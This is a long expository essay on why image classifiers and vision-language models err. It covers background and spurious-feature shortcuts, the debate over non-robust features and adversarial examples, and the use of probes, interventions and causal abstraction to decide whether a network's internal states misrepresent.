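For their main experiment, Beery and colleagues used pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. They had 57,868 pictures from 20 places in the American Southwest, covering 15 kinds of animal. They trained a network on pictures from ten of the places, then tested it on pictures taken there on other days and on pictures from nine new places. It mislabelled 19% of the animals at the places used in training and 41% at the new ones.

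A fixed camera records nearly the same background every time, so a network could learn to associate a particular slope with the animal that often crosses it. To see how much the background mattered, the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal. The error rates fell substantially, to 8% at familiar places and 20% at new ones. The remaining gap may come partly from the background left inside each box, but cameras, lighting and viewing angles also differ between places. In one failure the researchers show, the network mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon.

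A similar doubt applies to CounterAnimal, a newer collection of photographs. *SwordBench* (2026) describes it as showing 45 kinds of animal on common backgrounds and on uncommon ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP networks do worse on the uncommon backgrounds. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a gap in performance remained after the backgrounds were replaced with grey, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the errors mainly to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar animals. Photographs taken in unusual places tend to be unusual in other ways too, so an experiment meant to isolate the effect of the background has to keep the object the same.

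### The same object on different backgrounds

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the objects into nine broad groups, such as dogs, insects, vehicles and fish, and called the collection ImageNet-9. In one version, each object's background came from another picture in its own group, and in a second version it came from a picture in a randomly chosen group. Both versions have rough edges from the cutting and pasting, so the difference in classifiers' accuracy between them comes mostly from the misleading backgrounds.

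A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 82.3% with backgrounds from the same group as the object and 76.3% with random ones, a gap of 6 points. The other ImageNet-trained networks had gaps of 8 to 14 points, and networks trained only on the nine groups had gaps of 13 to 22 points. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain the larger gaps, because neither finer labels nor more training pictures made much difference.

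These averages mean that the object usually determined the label. But for 87.5% of the objects, the researchers found at least one background that made the network return the background's group. One background from an insect picture did this to about half of the objects that weren't insects. Because the researchers searched for the most damaging background for each object, the 87.5% is a poor guide to how often an ordinary background would mislead the network.

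Xiao and colleagues also write that networks "require" the background for about 35% of the test pictures. They counted a picture if the network labelled the original correctly but failed when the object was on a random background. "Require" seems too strong, since the new background may have caused errors that the network would not have made with no background at all. When they trained a network on objects with random backgrounds, its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across five kinds of background, though it did somewhat worse on the original pictures.

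Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, varied the mismatch by degrees. They removed the objects from 1,137 pictures, filled in the holes, and pasted in objects that were more or less closely related to the original one. To measure how closely two labels are related, they compared the weights that a classifier's last layer uses for each:

D_ij = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (‖u_i‖ ‖u_j‖)

Here u_i is the list of weights for label i. D is near 0 when the two lists point the same way and grows as they diverge. The researchers rescaled this distance and averaged it over ten networks. They then tested 35 networks, including CLIP. In every one, accuracy fell as the distance grew, and it was about 9 to 19 points lower for the most distant pairings than for the closest.

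The decline in accuracy depends on how distance is measured, and the curve looked different when Bersch and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The networks' errors therefore seem to follow the way classifiers group pictures, which may not match what people would call out of place. On some backgrounds, more often indoor or urban than natural, accuracy was even higher for more distant objects.

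### Birds on land and water

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, controlled how often each type of bird appeared with each background, unlike in ImageNet, where nobody controls this. To make their dataset, Waterbirds, they cut out photographs of birds and pasted them onto pictures of lakes, oceans or forests. The network had to classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

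There are four groups of pictures, one for each pairing of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever group the network handles worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of A_g

where A_g is the share of test pictures in group g that the network labels correctly. A ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average weights each group by its share of the training pictures, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of those. A network could get every one of them wrong and lose only about one point.

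The network had labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 exceptions. It could have memorised these while learning to classify the rest by background, which would explain why it failed on new exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy to between 85% and 86% by training the network to minimise the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and by preventing it from fitting its training pictures perfectly. Others have raised worst-group accuracy by retraining only the last layer, which suggests that the earlier layers already carried information about the bird.

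Worst-group accuracy can also change with which species are in a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of species in the rare group, and most existing training methods did notably worse. A good score on the original pictures is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds in general.

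CLIP shows a milder form of the same error without any training on Waterbirds. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land but 90.5% on water. It must have learned to associate birds with their surroundings from its web training pictures, where nobody had set the share of birds on matching backgrounds at 95%.

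### Features that trigger a label on their own

All these experiments test backgrounds that researchers had already thought of. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched all 1,000 ImageNet labels for features that nobody had suspected. They call a feature harmful if it is enough to produce an object's label when the object is absent.

Their search starts from the weighted sum that gives each label its score. For each label, they found the combinations of weighted measurements that vary most among its training pictures, and rewrote the score as

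f_k(x) = Σ α_l(x) + constant

where f_k(x) is the score of label k for picture x, and α_l(x) is the amount that combination l adds to it. One combination for "hummingbird" responded to bird feeders, which are visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures. A person looked at ten combinations for each label, together with the training pictures that activated them most and an artificial picture designed to activate them. This took about 13 hours for the whole of ImageNet. After a second person had checked the results, 322 harmful features remained, spread over 233 labels.

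The researchers then looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. Several networks labelled empty feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". The researchers collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features, keeping only those that at least two of four networks had mislabelled. The collection therefore can't be used to estimate how common these mistakes are, but it is useful for comparing networks.

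Their measure is the probability that a network gives a real hummingbird picture a higher "hummingbird" score than a picture of a feeder alone, averaged over the 100 features. A perfect network scores 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples scored 0.63. Three stronger networks trained only on the usual 1,000 labels scored between 0.80 and 0.88, and networks first trained on a larger version of ImageNet scored about 0.89 to 0.92. Deleting the positive contributions of the harmful combinations raised the ResNet-50's score to 0.76 and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only 0.6 points, so those combinations were causing part of the error.

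An empty feeder is a slightly unfair test because the network has to return one of 1,000 labels and "bird feeder" is not among them, so "hummingbird" may be the nearest label available. But the networks also returned "hummingbird" for photographs of bees on a feeder, even though "bee" is one of the labels.

### Vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures in words, so they can say that an object is absent. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested four such models, including GPT-5. The first 50 questions were about objects that suited the scene, such as whether a baseball field contained a bat. The next set asked about other objects, using the same pictures. Half of these questions were about unexpected objects that were present, and half were about plausible objects that were absent, such as a sheep in a field that contained only a cow. Average accuracy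 on the two kinds of question fell from 96–100% to 56–60%, where guessing would give 50%.

Li and colleagues argue that the pictures can't have become harder to see, because they are the same pictures. But the objects are different, and a vehicle at the edge of a baseball field may be smaller and less clear than the bat. In a larger test with 2,000 questions, GPT-5 found 71% of the unexpected objects and correctly reported 89% of the absent ones as absent, much better than the results from the 50 questions.

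In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to list items that often appear with an object, and a separate detector to sort photographs by whether those items were present. GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when such an item was present and 67.6% of the time when it was missing. In photographs without the object, false reports of it were 26 times as common when the item was present. The researchers reported the item with the largest effect for each object, so both results are close to the worst case. Telling the models about the misleading item did little to help.

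SpuriVerse has a similar limitation, because a test made from one strong model's mistakes is bound to be hard for models like it. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 types of misleading correlation from GPT-4o's mistakes, and the best of 15 models answered only 37.1% of the resulting questions correctly.

The older figures do not apply directly to these systems. Hosseini and colleagues consider Waterbirds too easy for models that can answer questions about pictures without further training. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP resisted misleading features, including 50 from the search by Neuhaus and colleagues, better than ordinary classifiers did, and that larger versions of CLIP did better still. But GPT-5 still made both of the old errors, missing objects in odd places and reporting objects that only the scene suggested. These tests do not show how often the stronger models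 released since then make the same mistakes.

### The background as honest evidence

A defender of these networks can argue that nothing is wrong with using the background, because if most animals photographed on grass are cows, a faint animal on grass is probably a cow. Xiao and colleagues point out that people use context too, especially when an object is blurred, and Neuhaus and colleagues agree that some uses of context are harmless.

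The Waterbirds frequencies show how strong this argument can be. About 3,490 training pictures showed a landbird on land and 56 showed a waterbird there, so the odds that a bird on land is a landbird are about 62 to 1. Suppose an unclear bird has an appearance that is 20 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird. If its appearance doesn't depend on where it was pasted, we can divide 62 by 20 to get the combined odds, which still favour "landbird" by about 3 to 1. A network that made the best possible use of its training pictures would therefore mislabel some waterbirds on land. If the appearance were 1,000 times as likely for a waterbird, the odds would favour "waterbird" by about 16 to 1, and the network should choose that label despite the background.

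This defence requires the network to treat the background as evidence that a clear view of the object can outweigh. The results with the most damaging backgrounds count against this, because people can easily recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures. The comparison by object size in *ORIC* is more mixed. When objects were unexpected, the detection rate of InternVL3, an open model, fell by 19 points for small objects and 10 points for large ones, as we would expect if context mattered less for objects that are easier to see. GPT-5's rate fell by about 10 points for both sizes.

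The other test is whether the background is enough without the object. Bersch and colleagues found that six networks, choosing among 1,000 labels, guessed the missing object's exact label from the background 13.3% of the time. This shows that backgrounds are informative, but the networks had no way to answer that the object was missing. GPT-5 could give that answer in *ORIC*, and it did so for most of the absent objects, so a suggestive scene was usually not enough to make it report an object. The 26-fold increase in *SpurLens* does not necessarily contradict this, because a rate can rise 26-fold and still be low.

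The bees on the feeder are harder for the defence to explain, but they do not refute it. Neuhaus and colleagues note that hummingbird feeders appeared in the training pictures only under the label "hummingbird". In those pictures, a feeder is almost proof of a hummingbird, so a network that used feeders as evidence would behave much like one that had learned that feeders are part of what the label means. Researchers can distinguish the two networks only if the training pictures include feeders without hummingbirds. On this defence, the error was reasonable given the training pictures, but the label is still false, and a state that means "hummingbird" would still misrepresent the bee.

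### Where the error arises

Suppose that a network labels a gull in a forest "landbird". A state that means "forest" may be active and accurate. A state that means "waterbird" may also be active, but with too little weight to change the label. Alternatively, no state may have responded to the gull, or a state that means "landbird" may have been active when it should not have been. A state misrepresents the bird by being active only in the last case, but the false label is the same in all of them. Researchers can't tell these cases apart just by changing the background.

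Bersch and colleagues examined the activations inside a vision transformer. This network has activations for each image patch and a summary that combines information from the patches to produce the label. The researchers applied the final label weights to each patch to find the label it would give by itself. In some of the errors, many patches gave the right label but the summary gave a wrong one. In the last layer, the patches moved further towards the object's label while the summary moved away from it. A simple rule that used the positions of the patches to choose between the network's top two labels corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong.

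In these cases the fault seems to lie in how the network combines its evidence, since it did not simply miss the object. But these cases explain only part of the problem. In most of the extra errors on distant backgrounds, few patches gave the object's label at all. The method is also limited because training fitted the label weights to the summary, not to the patches. A patch that gives the label "hen" under those weights may represent a hen, but it may equally represent feathers, which often appear in pictures with that label.

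## Training on altered images and the case for non-robust features

People can see grass, bird feeders and elephant skin, but a network may also use patterns too faint for people to notice. Researchers can't cut these patterns out of one photograph and paste them into another, so Ilyas and colleagues studied them indirectly. They altered training pictures, trained a new network only on the altered ones, and measured how well it labelled ordinary pictures.

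### A faint pattern spread over many pixels

In their terms, a feature f is useful if its value f(x) on an image x correlates with the label y (+1 or −1), meaning that y times f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is non-robust if the worst small change to the image, within limits the researcher sets, can destroy that correlation.

Suppose that a picture has 10,000 pixels and a label y of +1 or −1, and that each pixel's value is 0.1 · y plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only about 54% of the time. Let f be the average of all the pixels. Its mean is still 0.1 · y, but averaging divides the noise by the square root of 10,000, so its standard deviation is only 0.01. The mean of f is therefore ten standard deviations from zero, and the sign of f almost always matches the label.

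An opponent who shifts every pixel by 0.2 against the label moves the average from 0.1 · y to −0.1 · y. Each pixel moves by only a fifth of its noise, yet the feature now predicts the wrong label as reliably as it predicted the right one. A stronger feature would still predict the right label after the same shift. If 100 pixels in one corner had a mean of 2 · y, their average would fall only to 1.8 · y.

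Whether a feature is robust depends on which changes the researcher permits. If each pixel could change by at most 0.05, the average of the 10,000 pixels would stay at 0.05 · y or better, so it would count as robust. Robustness is also defined without reference to eyesight, so how sensitive people are to such patterns is a separate question.

Ilyas and colleagues also worked out why training would favour a faint pattern. In their simplest model, measurement i has a mean of μ_i · y and a variance of σ_i². If the measurements are independent, the most accurate classifier gives each one the weight

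w_i = μ_i / σ_i²

A visible measurement with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 gets a weight of 1. The average of the 10,000 pixels has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0001, so it gets a weight of 1,000.

Adversarial training changes this balance by fitting the network to the most damaging permitted version of each picture, which in this model is much like making every measurement noisier. If it added 0.1 to both variances, the weight on the pixel average would fall from 1,000 to about 1, while the weight on the visible measurement would fall only to 0.91. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) suggests that interference between features inside a network is another reason adversarial training discards non-robust ones.

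### A training set rebuilt from robust features

For their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. Each picture consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. They capped the total change to a picture, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, at 0.5. Spread evenly, that changes each number by less than 1% of the brightness range.

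They first trained a network adversarially. Then they rebuilt every training picture x by starting from a different photograph, chosen at random, and adjusting its pixels to make

‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

as small as possible. Here x_r is the rebuilt picture and g lists the activations in the layer just before the output. The rebuilt picture kept the label of x. In principle, it contains whatever the adversarially trained network measured in x, and everything else in it comes from a photograph that has nothing to do with the label. The researchers call the result a "robustified" training set. As a control, they rebuilt the pictures again using the activations of an ordinary network.

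They then trained new networks on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way. The table gives each network's accuracy (%) on the original test pictures, both unaltered and with the most damaging changes the researchers could find.

| Training | No change | Change of up to 0.25 | Change of up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, on robustified pictures | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
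| Ordinary, on control pictures | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The network trained on robustified pictures resisted small changes fairly well, even though its training didn't penalise it for failing to. The control network didn't resist them, so rebuilding the pictures can't alone explain the difference. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that a network's vulnerability depends on its training pictures as well as its training method.

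Harsher tests have weakened this result. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a stronger set of attacks and let each pixel value change by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. A network trained on robustified pictures was right only 12.4% of the time. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports that such a network was right 42.2% of the time with changes of up to 3/255 and 2.0% with changes of up to 8/255. An adversarially trained network scored 83.2% and 61.6% on the same tests.

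The same paper's explanation is that a robust feature may consist of many non-robust ones, which ordinary training can pick up again. The researchers used the activations of the network trained on robustified pictures to rebuild the training set a second time. The new pictures looked much more like the control pictures than like the robustified ones, which suggests that the network had gone back to using faint patterns. The first experiment therefore shows that changing the training pictures changes how vulnerable a network is, but it does not cleanly separate the two kinds of feature.

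### A training set in which every label looks wrong

The second experiment tests the faint patterns more directly. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and chose a new label for each training picture. They then changed each picture very slightly, so that the network gave it the new label, and stored it under that label. To people, the collection would look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

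In one version, the new labels were chosen at random. The new network labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. On a set of larger ImageNet photographs, sorted into nine groups of animals, the figure was 87.9%.

In the other version they replaced each label with the next one on the list. If this turns "deer" into "dog", every training picture labelled "dog" shows a deer, slightly altered so that the first network labels it "dog". A new network that used only what people can see would learn to label deer "dog", and would get every ordinary test picture wrong. The new network labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly and 64.4% of the ImageNet ones. On CIFAR-10 it gave only 16.2% of the pictures the next label on the list, as a network using only visible features would, and gave the remaining 40% some other wrong label.

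When the researchers made the shifted-label pictures with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed. A new network trained on these pictures was right 5.8% of the time and followed the visible rule 65.5% of the time. The alterations no longer contained faint patterns that strongly predicted the new labels, so the new network learned from what was visible.

The original finding has held up in other tests. The networks trained on altered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified 55% of a newer set of test photographs after training on random labels, and 44% after training on shifted labels. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* replicated the experiment and reports 62.0% on the original test pictures for random labels and 33.4% for shifted labels.

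*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-label version with five collections of medical images. The new networks reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue samples, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where it would give 50%.

They also compared ordinary training with adversarial training on the unaltered medical images. On the tissue samples, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%, but it raised average accuracy on blurred or otherwise degraded test images from 24.9% to 45.8%. The faint patterns therefore seem to behave like shortcut features. But all the images were only 32 pixels wide, and they tested only artificial damage, so hospital equipment might give different results.

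### What the altered pictures contain

New networks trained on adversarially altered pictures labelled ordinary pictures well enough that at least some of the alterations must have changed measurements that help to label ordinary pictures. Researchers had often treated adversarial examples as aberrations. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes what would follow if they were only aberrations. The original network would have put a large weight on a measurement unrelated to the labels of ordinary pictures, so a small change to that measurement would change the label it gave. A new network trained on the altered pictures would learn to depend on the same useless measurement and would do badly on ordinary pictures, but the new networks did much better than that.

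This supports the feature reading. Take a picture of a deer that someone has altered so that a network labels it "dog". If the alteration added a pattern that ordinary photographs of dogs contain, then a state that responds to this pattern is responding to something that is really there. On the feature reading the state is accurate, as it is in a photograph of a dog, and the mistake lies in the step from the pattern to the label. (Whether the pattern belongs to dogs, or to the way people take and store photographs of them, is another matter.)

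The category reading is still possible. A state that means "dog" could respond to the pattern because images of dogs usually contain it, and the altered deer image would then mislead the classifier by imitating a real sign of a dog. But defenders of this reading can no longer dismiss the alteration as meaningless noise and conclude from that that the state must be wrong.

Non-robust features may also cause errors on unaltered pictures. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test photographs on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features that mislead the standard networks. If that is right, the two readings disagree about these photographs in the same way they disagree about the empty meadow.

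### Leaks from the first network

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on the experiments, with replies. One objection was that the altered pictures might still teach the new network visible features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that visible features, or at least robust ones, could account for at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy in the random-label version.

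An example adapted from the reply by Engstrom and colleagues shows how this could happen. Suppose that a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an alteration can move it by 0.1. With random labels, about half the pictures labelled "dog" show cats. The alterations push the feature towards "dog" in all the pictures with that label, giving 0.9 for the cats and −1.1 for the dogs, an average of −0.1. The pictures labelled "cat" average +0.1. This difference is tiny, but it has the same sign as the difference between real cats and dogs, and a network could learn it from thousands of examples.

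This can't happen in the shifted-label version. If there are only two categories, every picture labelled "dog" now shows a cat, with a robust feature value of 0.9, and every picture labelled "cat" shows a dog, with a value of −0.9. The robust feature is still strongly associated with the wrong label, so it can only lower the new network's accuracy on ordinary pictures. The shifted labels also deal with another case from Goh's *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), in which a robust feature mixed with useless noise counts as non-robust under the definitions.

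The 43.7% accuracy is therefore better evidence for faint patterns than the higher 63.3%. Mouton and colleagues used only random labels, and write that a network that beats chance in this setup must be using non-robust features "alone". Goh's result shows that this claim is too strong. But if leakage in medical images were similar to what he found on ImageNet, it would not explain all of their networks' accuracy.

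In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) argued that the experiment is a special case of learning from errors. Wallace trained a network on unaltered pictures whose labels were all wrong, and it could still label ordinary test pictures. On this view, the new network succeeds because information about the categories leaks to it from the first network.

Engstrom and colleagues mostly accept this description. In their example, a moderately accurate network has come to associate green backgrounds with frogs, so it labels a horse on grass "frog". A new network that learns from this mistake will also associate green with frogs, and will get many real frogs right. They call this feature distillation, and say it is what they had proposed all along. The features passed from one network to the next must help with ordinary pictures, or the new network would do badly on them. The new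 network can't be copying the first one's weights, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs.

Wallace's result limits what the experiments prove. A network can learn from wrong labels by using features as easy to see as a green background, so its success alone is not evidence of faint patterns. In Wallace's version, the information comes from which wrong label each picture received. In the shifted-label version, a fixed rule, not the first network, determines every new label, so anything useful that passes to the new network must come through the small alterations.

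### Whether the features help under other training methods

All these networks learned from labelled pictures. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features would also help networks that learn in other ways. They rebuilt training sets from the activations of adversarially trained and ordinary networks, as in the first experiment, and trained new networks on them by four methods. One method used the labels. The other three trained a network to match two altered versions of the same picture, to fill in missing patches, or to remove noise. The researchers then used labelled pictures to train a linear classifier on each network's activations.

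They measured how useful a feature was under a training method T by

relative usefulness = U(g, T) / U(T)

where U(g, T) is the accuracy after training on pictures that contain only the feature g, and U(T) is the accuracy after training on ordinary pictures. (The letter g here stands for a feature, not a list of activations.) On a collection with 200 categories, robust features scored 0.88 when the network learned from labels and 0.86 when it learned by removing noise. Non-robust features scored 0.65 with labels but only 0.14 with noise removal. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.79 for robust features and 0.31 for non-robust ones.

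Similarly, adversarial examples made for one network often fooled networks of other designs if all of them had learned from labels, but seldom fooled networks trained by a different method. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training, not "real" features.

Their measurements are convincing, but whether the features are "real" depends on the definition. They count a feature as truly useful only if it helps under every method, partly because they expect this of the features that people use. A pattern in photographs can predict their labels without helping a network fill in a missing patch. The noise-removal method also adds heavy random noise to the picture, and Ilyas and colleagues point out that noise should harm non-robust features more than robust ones. The low scores may also partly reflect how the training sets were built. Each rebuilt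 picture in the non-robust set still mostly showed the unrelated photograph it started from, and training without labels does little to make a network learn patterns that are less visible.

The results do limit the feature reading. A network responds to these patterns mainly because they helped it predict a label. They are not general-purpose parts of an image, like edges or colours, that any good vision system would pick up. Someone who thinks training determines what a state represents could take this as a reason to say the state means "dog".

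### Altered pictures that carry no useful feature

Some adversarial examples seem to be simply faults in one network. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered pictures in ways that changed one network's label but not other networks' labels, and found that a new network could not learn the categories from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* confirms this. Networks trained on such pictures reached 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with shifted ones, about what guessing would give.

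Engstrom and colleagues accept this, but reply that repairing these faults would not be enough, because a network that uses non-robust features would still be vulnerable to changes in them. They also see Nakkiran's result as supporting their explanation of why adversarial examples often fool several networks at once. If networks share non-robust features, an alteration that changes those features should transfer between networks, while an alteration that contains no useful feature should not.

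To estimate how common adversarial bugs are, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* compared each network with four others of the same design, trained on the same pictures from different random starting points. Each alteration's score was the change it caused in the four networks' average output, divided by the usual difference in that output between ordinary pictures from the two categories involved. A score near 1 means the alteration affected the other networks about as much as a real change of category. A score near 0 means it affected almost nothing except the network it was made for, as an adversarial bug would.

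The share of bugs fell sharply as the allowed change grew. Among alterations that changed an ordinary network's label, 64.3% scored below 0.1 when each number could change by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. This fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The cutoff of 0.1 is arbitrary, and the paper acknowledges that there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds. This measure would also count a useful pattern as a bug if only one of the five networks had learned it.

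Other evidence suggests that the difference is real. When the researchers randomly cropped, turned or recoloured the pictures, typical adversarial examples kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while pictures made with Nakkiran's method returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time. The researchers also tried a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its own weights. This greatly reduced the share of bugs among small alterations, but the average change needed to manipulate the useful features stayed the same. Adversarial training raised that average about fourfold.

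These bugs are errors on the feature reading too. Suppose a state represents a faint pattern found in photographs of dogs, and someone activates it in a picture of a deer by exploiting a quirk of the network's weights, without adding the pattern. The state misrepresents the picture whether it means "dog" or the pattern, because the picture contains neither. Widening the state's content to "the pattern or anything else that activates the state" would remove the error only by making it impossible for the state to be wrong about any picture, which is the disjunction problem again.

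The success of the new networks shows that photographs contain predictive patterns that people do not use, and that networks can learn to label pictures from them. It does not show that every adversarial error accurately detects such a pattern. Accuracy on ordinary pictures reflects the whole altered training set, so a network could reach 43.7% even if many of the alterations contained nothing useful.

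## Decoding and altering a network's internal states

A network may label a gull in a forest "landbird" because it failed to detect the gull or because it gave the forest more weight. To find out which, researchers read information out of the network's activations, or change the activations and see whether the label changes.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier whose input is a network's activations. To test whether a layer carries information about birds, a researcher runs many pictures through the network, stores the layer's activations h for each picture, and trains the probe to name the type of bird from h alone. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe, as the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes it, computes

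p = softmax(W · h + b)

where W and b are the probe's own weights and constants, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If the probe does well on new pictures, the layer carries information about the bird.

The network may not use that information, because the probe's weights are not the network's. Suppose that the last layer holds only two measurements, s for the bird and g for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. The network computes

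score = 0.2 · s + g

and outputs "waterbird" if the score is positive. For a gull in a forest, s is +1 and g is −1, so the score is −0.8 and the label is "landbird". A probe that put all its weight on s would name every bird correctly, even though s never changes the network's label when the background is clear. The survey adds that more complex probes are riskier in this respect. A powerful probe may work out the type of bird from raw material that the network never combines.

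An intervention tests whether the network uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the network up to the layer in question, replaces the activation with another value, and then runs the remaining layers. In the example, changing g to +1 raises the score to 1.2 and changes the label to "waterbird". Changing s to −1 lowers the score to −1.2 but does not change the label. If the background were unclear, with g at 0.1, changing s would change the label, so the result of an intervention depends on the pictures chosen.

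Researchers often take the new value from a run on a second picture, such as one of a gull on a lake. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* calls this an interchange intervention. This method keeps the altered activation within the range that real pictures produce, but no photograph may produce that activation in combination with the others from the first picture.

### When a state counts as wrong

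Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) turned these two techniques into tests of whether a state represents something. In one of her language examples, a network classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if one of the network's internal states can misrepresent a word.

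Harding divides a network at a chosen layer into an upstream part, which produces the activations, and a downstream part, which turns them into an output. The activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information to perform its task, and if the activations for a particular input could misrepresent the property. She counts activations as incorrect if they lead the downstream part to process the input as though it had a property that it lacks. Such an error usually makes the output worse, but not always.

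The last criterion is needed because information cannot be false on the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict definition. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, he held that a state carries the information that something is so only if it is so. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls Harding's third criterion redundant for its purposes, but it also requires belief-like states to be accurate, which would be pointless if they could not be inaccurate.

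Harding says errors can arise in two ways. The upstream part of the network may go wrong, or it may work as it always has while the inputs change. The gull in the forest looks like the second kind, since forests were a good sign of landbirds in the training pictures. She notes that some theories of content would not count the second kind as misrepresentation.

Her tests use interventions she calls "ablate", "modify" and "correct". For a bird classifier, a researcher could remove the information about the bird from the internal state and see whether accuracy falls, make the state indicate the wrong bird and see whether the label changes to match, or correct a wrong state and see whether the label improves.

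In the two-measurement example, however, correcting the label by changing g would not show whether g means "waterbird" or "water". Someone might suppose that it means "waterbird" because it matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. For the gull in the forest, changing g from −1 to +1 corrects the label. That would happen whether g meant "waterbird" and misrepresented the gull, or meant "water" and correctly represented the forest.

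Under Harding's definition, which refers to the task, g is incorrect because the task is to name birds and g leads the later processing to treat the gull as a landbird. *Representation in large language models* objects that a general account of representation should not depend on a task. If it does, the people who set the task help determine what g represents, and no experiment on the network alone can establish it.

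### A network that takes two different faces to be the same

Geiger, Harding and Icard, in their paper on causal abstraction, discuss a case that is simpler because everyone agrees on how the task should be done. The network receives two shapes and two faces. It has to say whether the relation between the shapes (same or different) matches the relation between the faces. A simple circuit can do this in three steps:

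B₁ = 1 if the shapes are the same, otherwise 0
B₂ = 1 if the faces are the same, otherwise 0
C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

A network can make each comparison with a pair of units. If x₃ and x₄ are the two faces, with 1 for a smile and 0 for a frown, the units for the faces compute

u = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and v = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

The values u and v are both 0 when the faces match, and exactly one is positive when they differ, so the condition u = v corresponds to B₂. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if interventions on the two have matching effects. Setting B₂ to 0 in the circuit must change the answer in the same way as making u and v unequal in the network. If both faces are smiling, this intervention makes the state wrongly indicate that they differ. The answer will then also be wrong, provided the comparison of shapes is correct.

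The imperfect network that Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine almost matches this circuit, but it treats two different inputs as the same. Suppose both are faces. If the network's state means "the same", as it does in this circuit, the network seems to misrepresent the pair. But a second circuit, identical except that its B₂ is also 1 for this one pair, would fit the network better. On that circuit, the state means "the same, or that particular pair", and the network has made no mistake. Choosing between the two circuits raises the disjunction problem again.

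The paper gives some reasons for preferring the first circuit even though it fits less well. The circuit is simpler, and simpler descriptions may better predict what a system will do with new inputs. The network may also belong to a larger system that treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. Predictions about new inputs can be tested. For example, a child who has learned the general rule from shapes and faces should also be able to apply it to shapes and arrows, as long as the child can tell up from down.

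These reasons work for the faces, where the better-fitting circuit contains an arbitrary exception. They give less support to the category reading of an image classifier, because the rival description is often simple too. "Top right or bottom left" is no more contrived than "star", and it correctly predicts that the network trained on stars and moons will fail when the shapes move. By the paper's own standard, the location circuit describes that network better, and under that description the network's state was accurate when the moon was at the top right. The category reading is stronger when a network's output matches the category on most new pictures, with only scattered exceptions.

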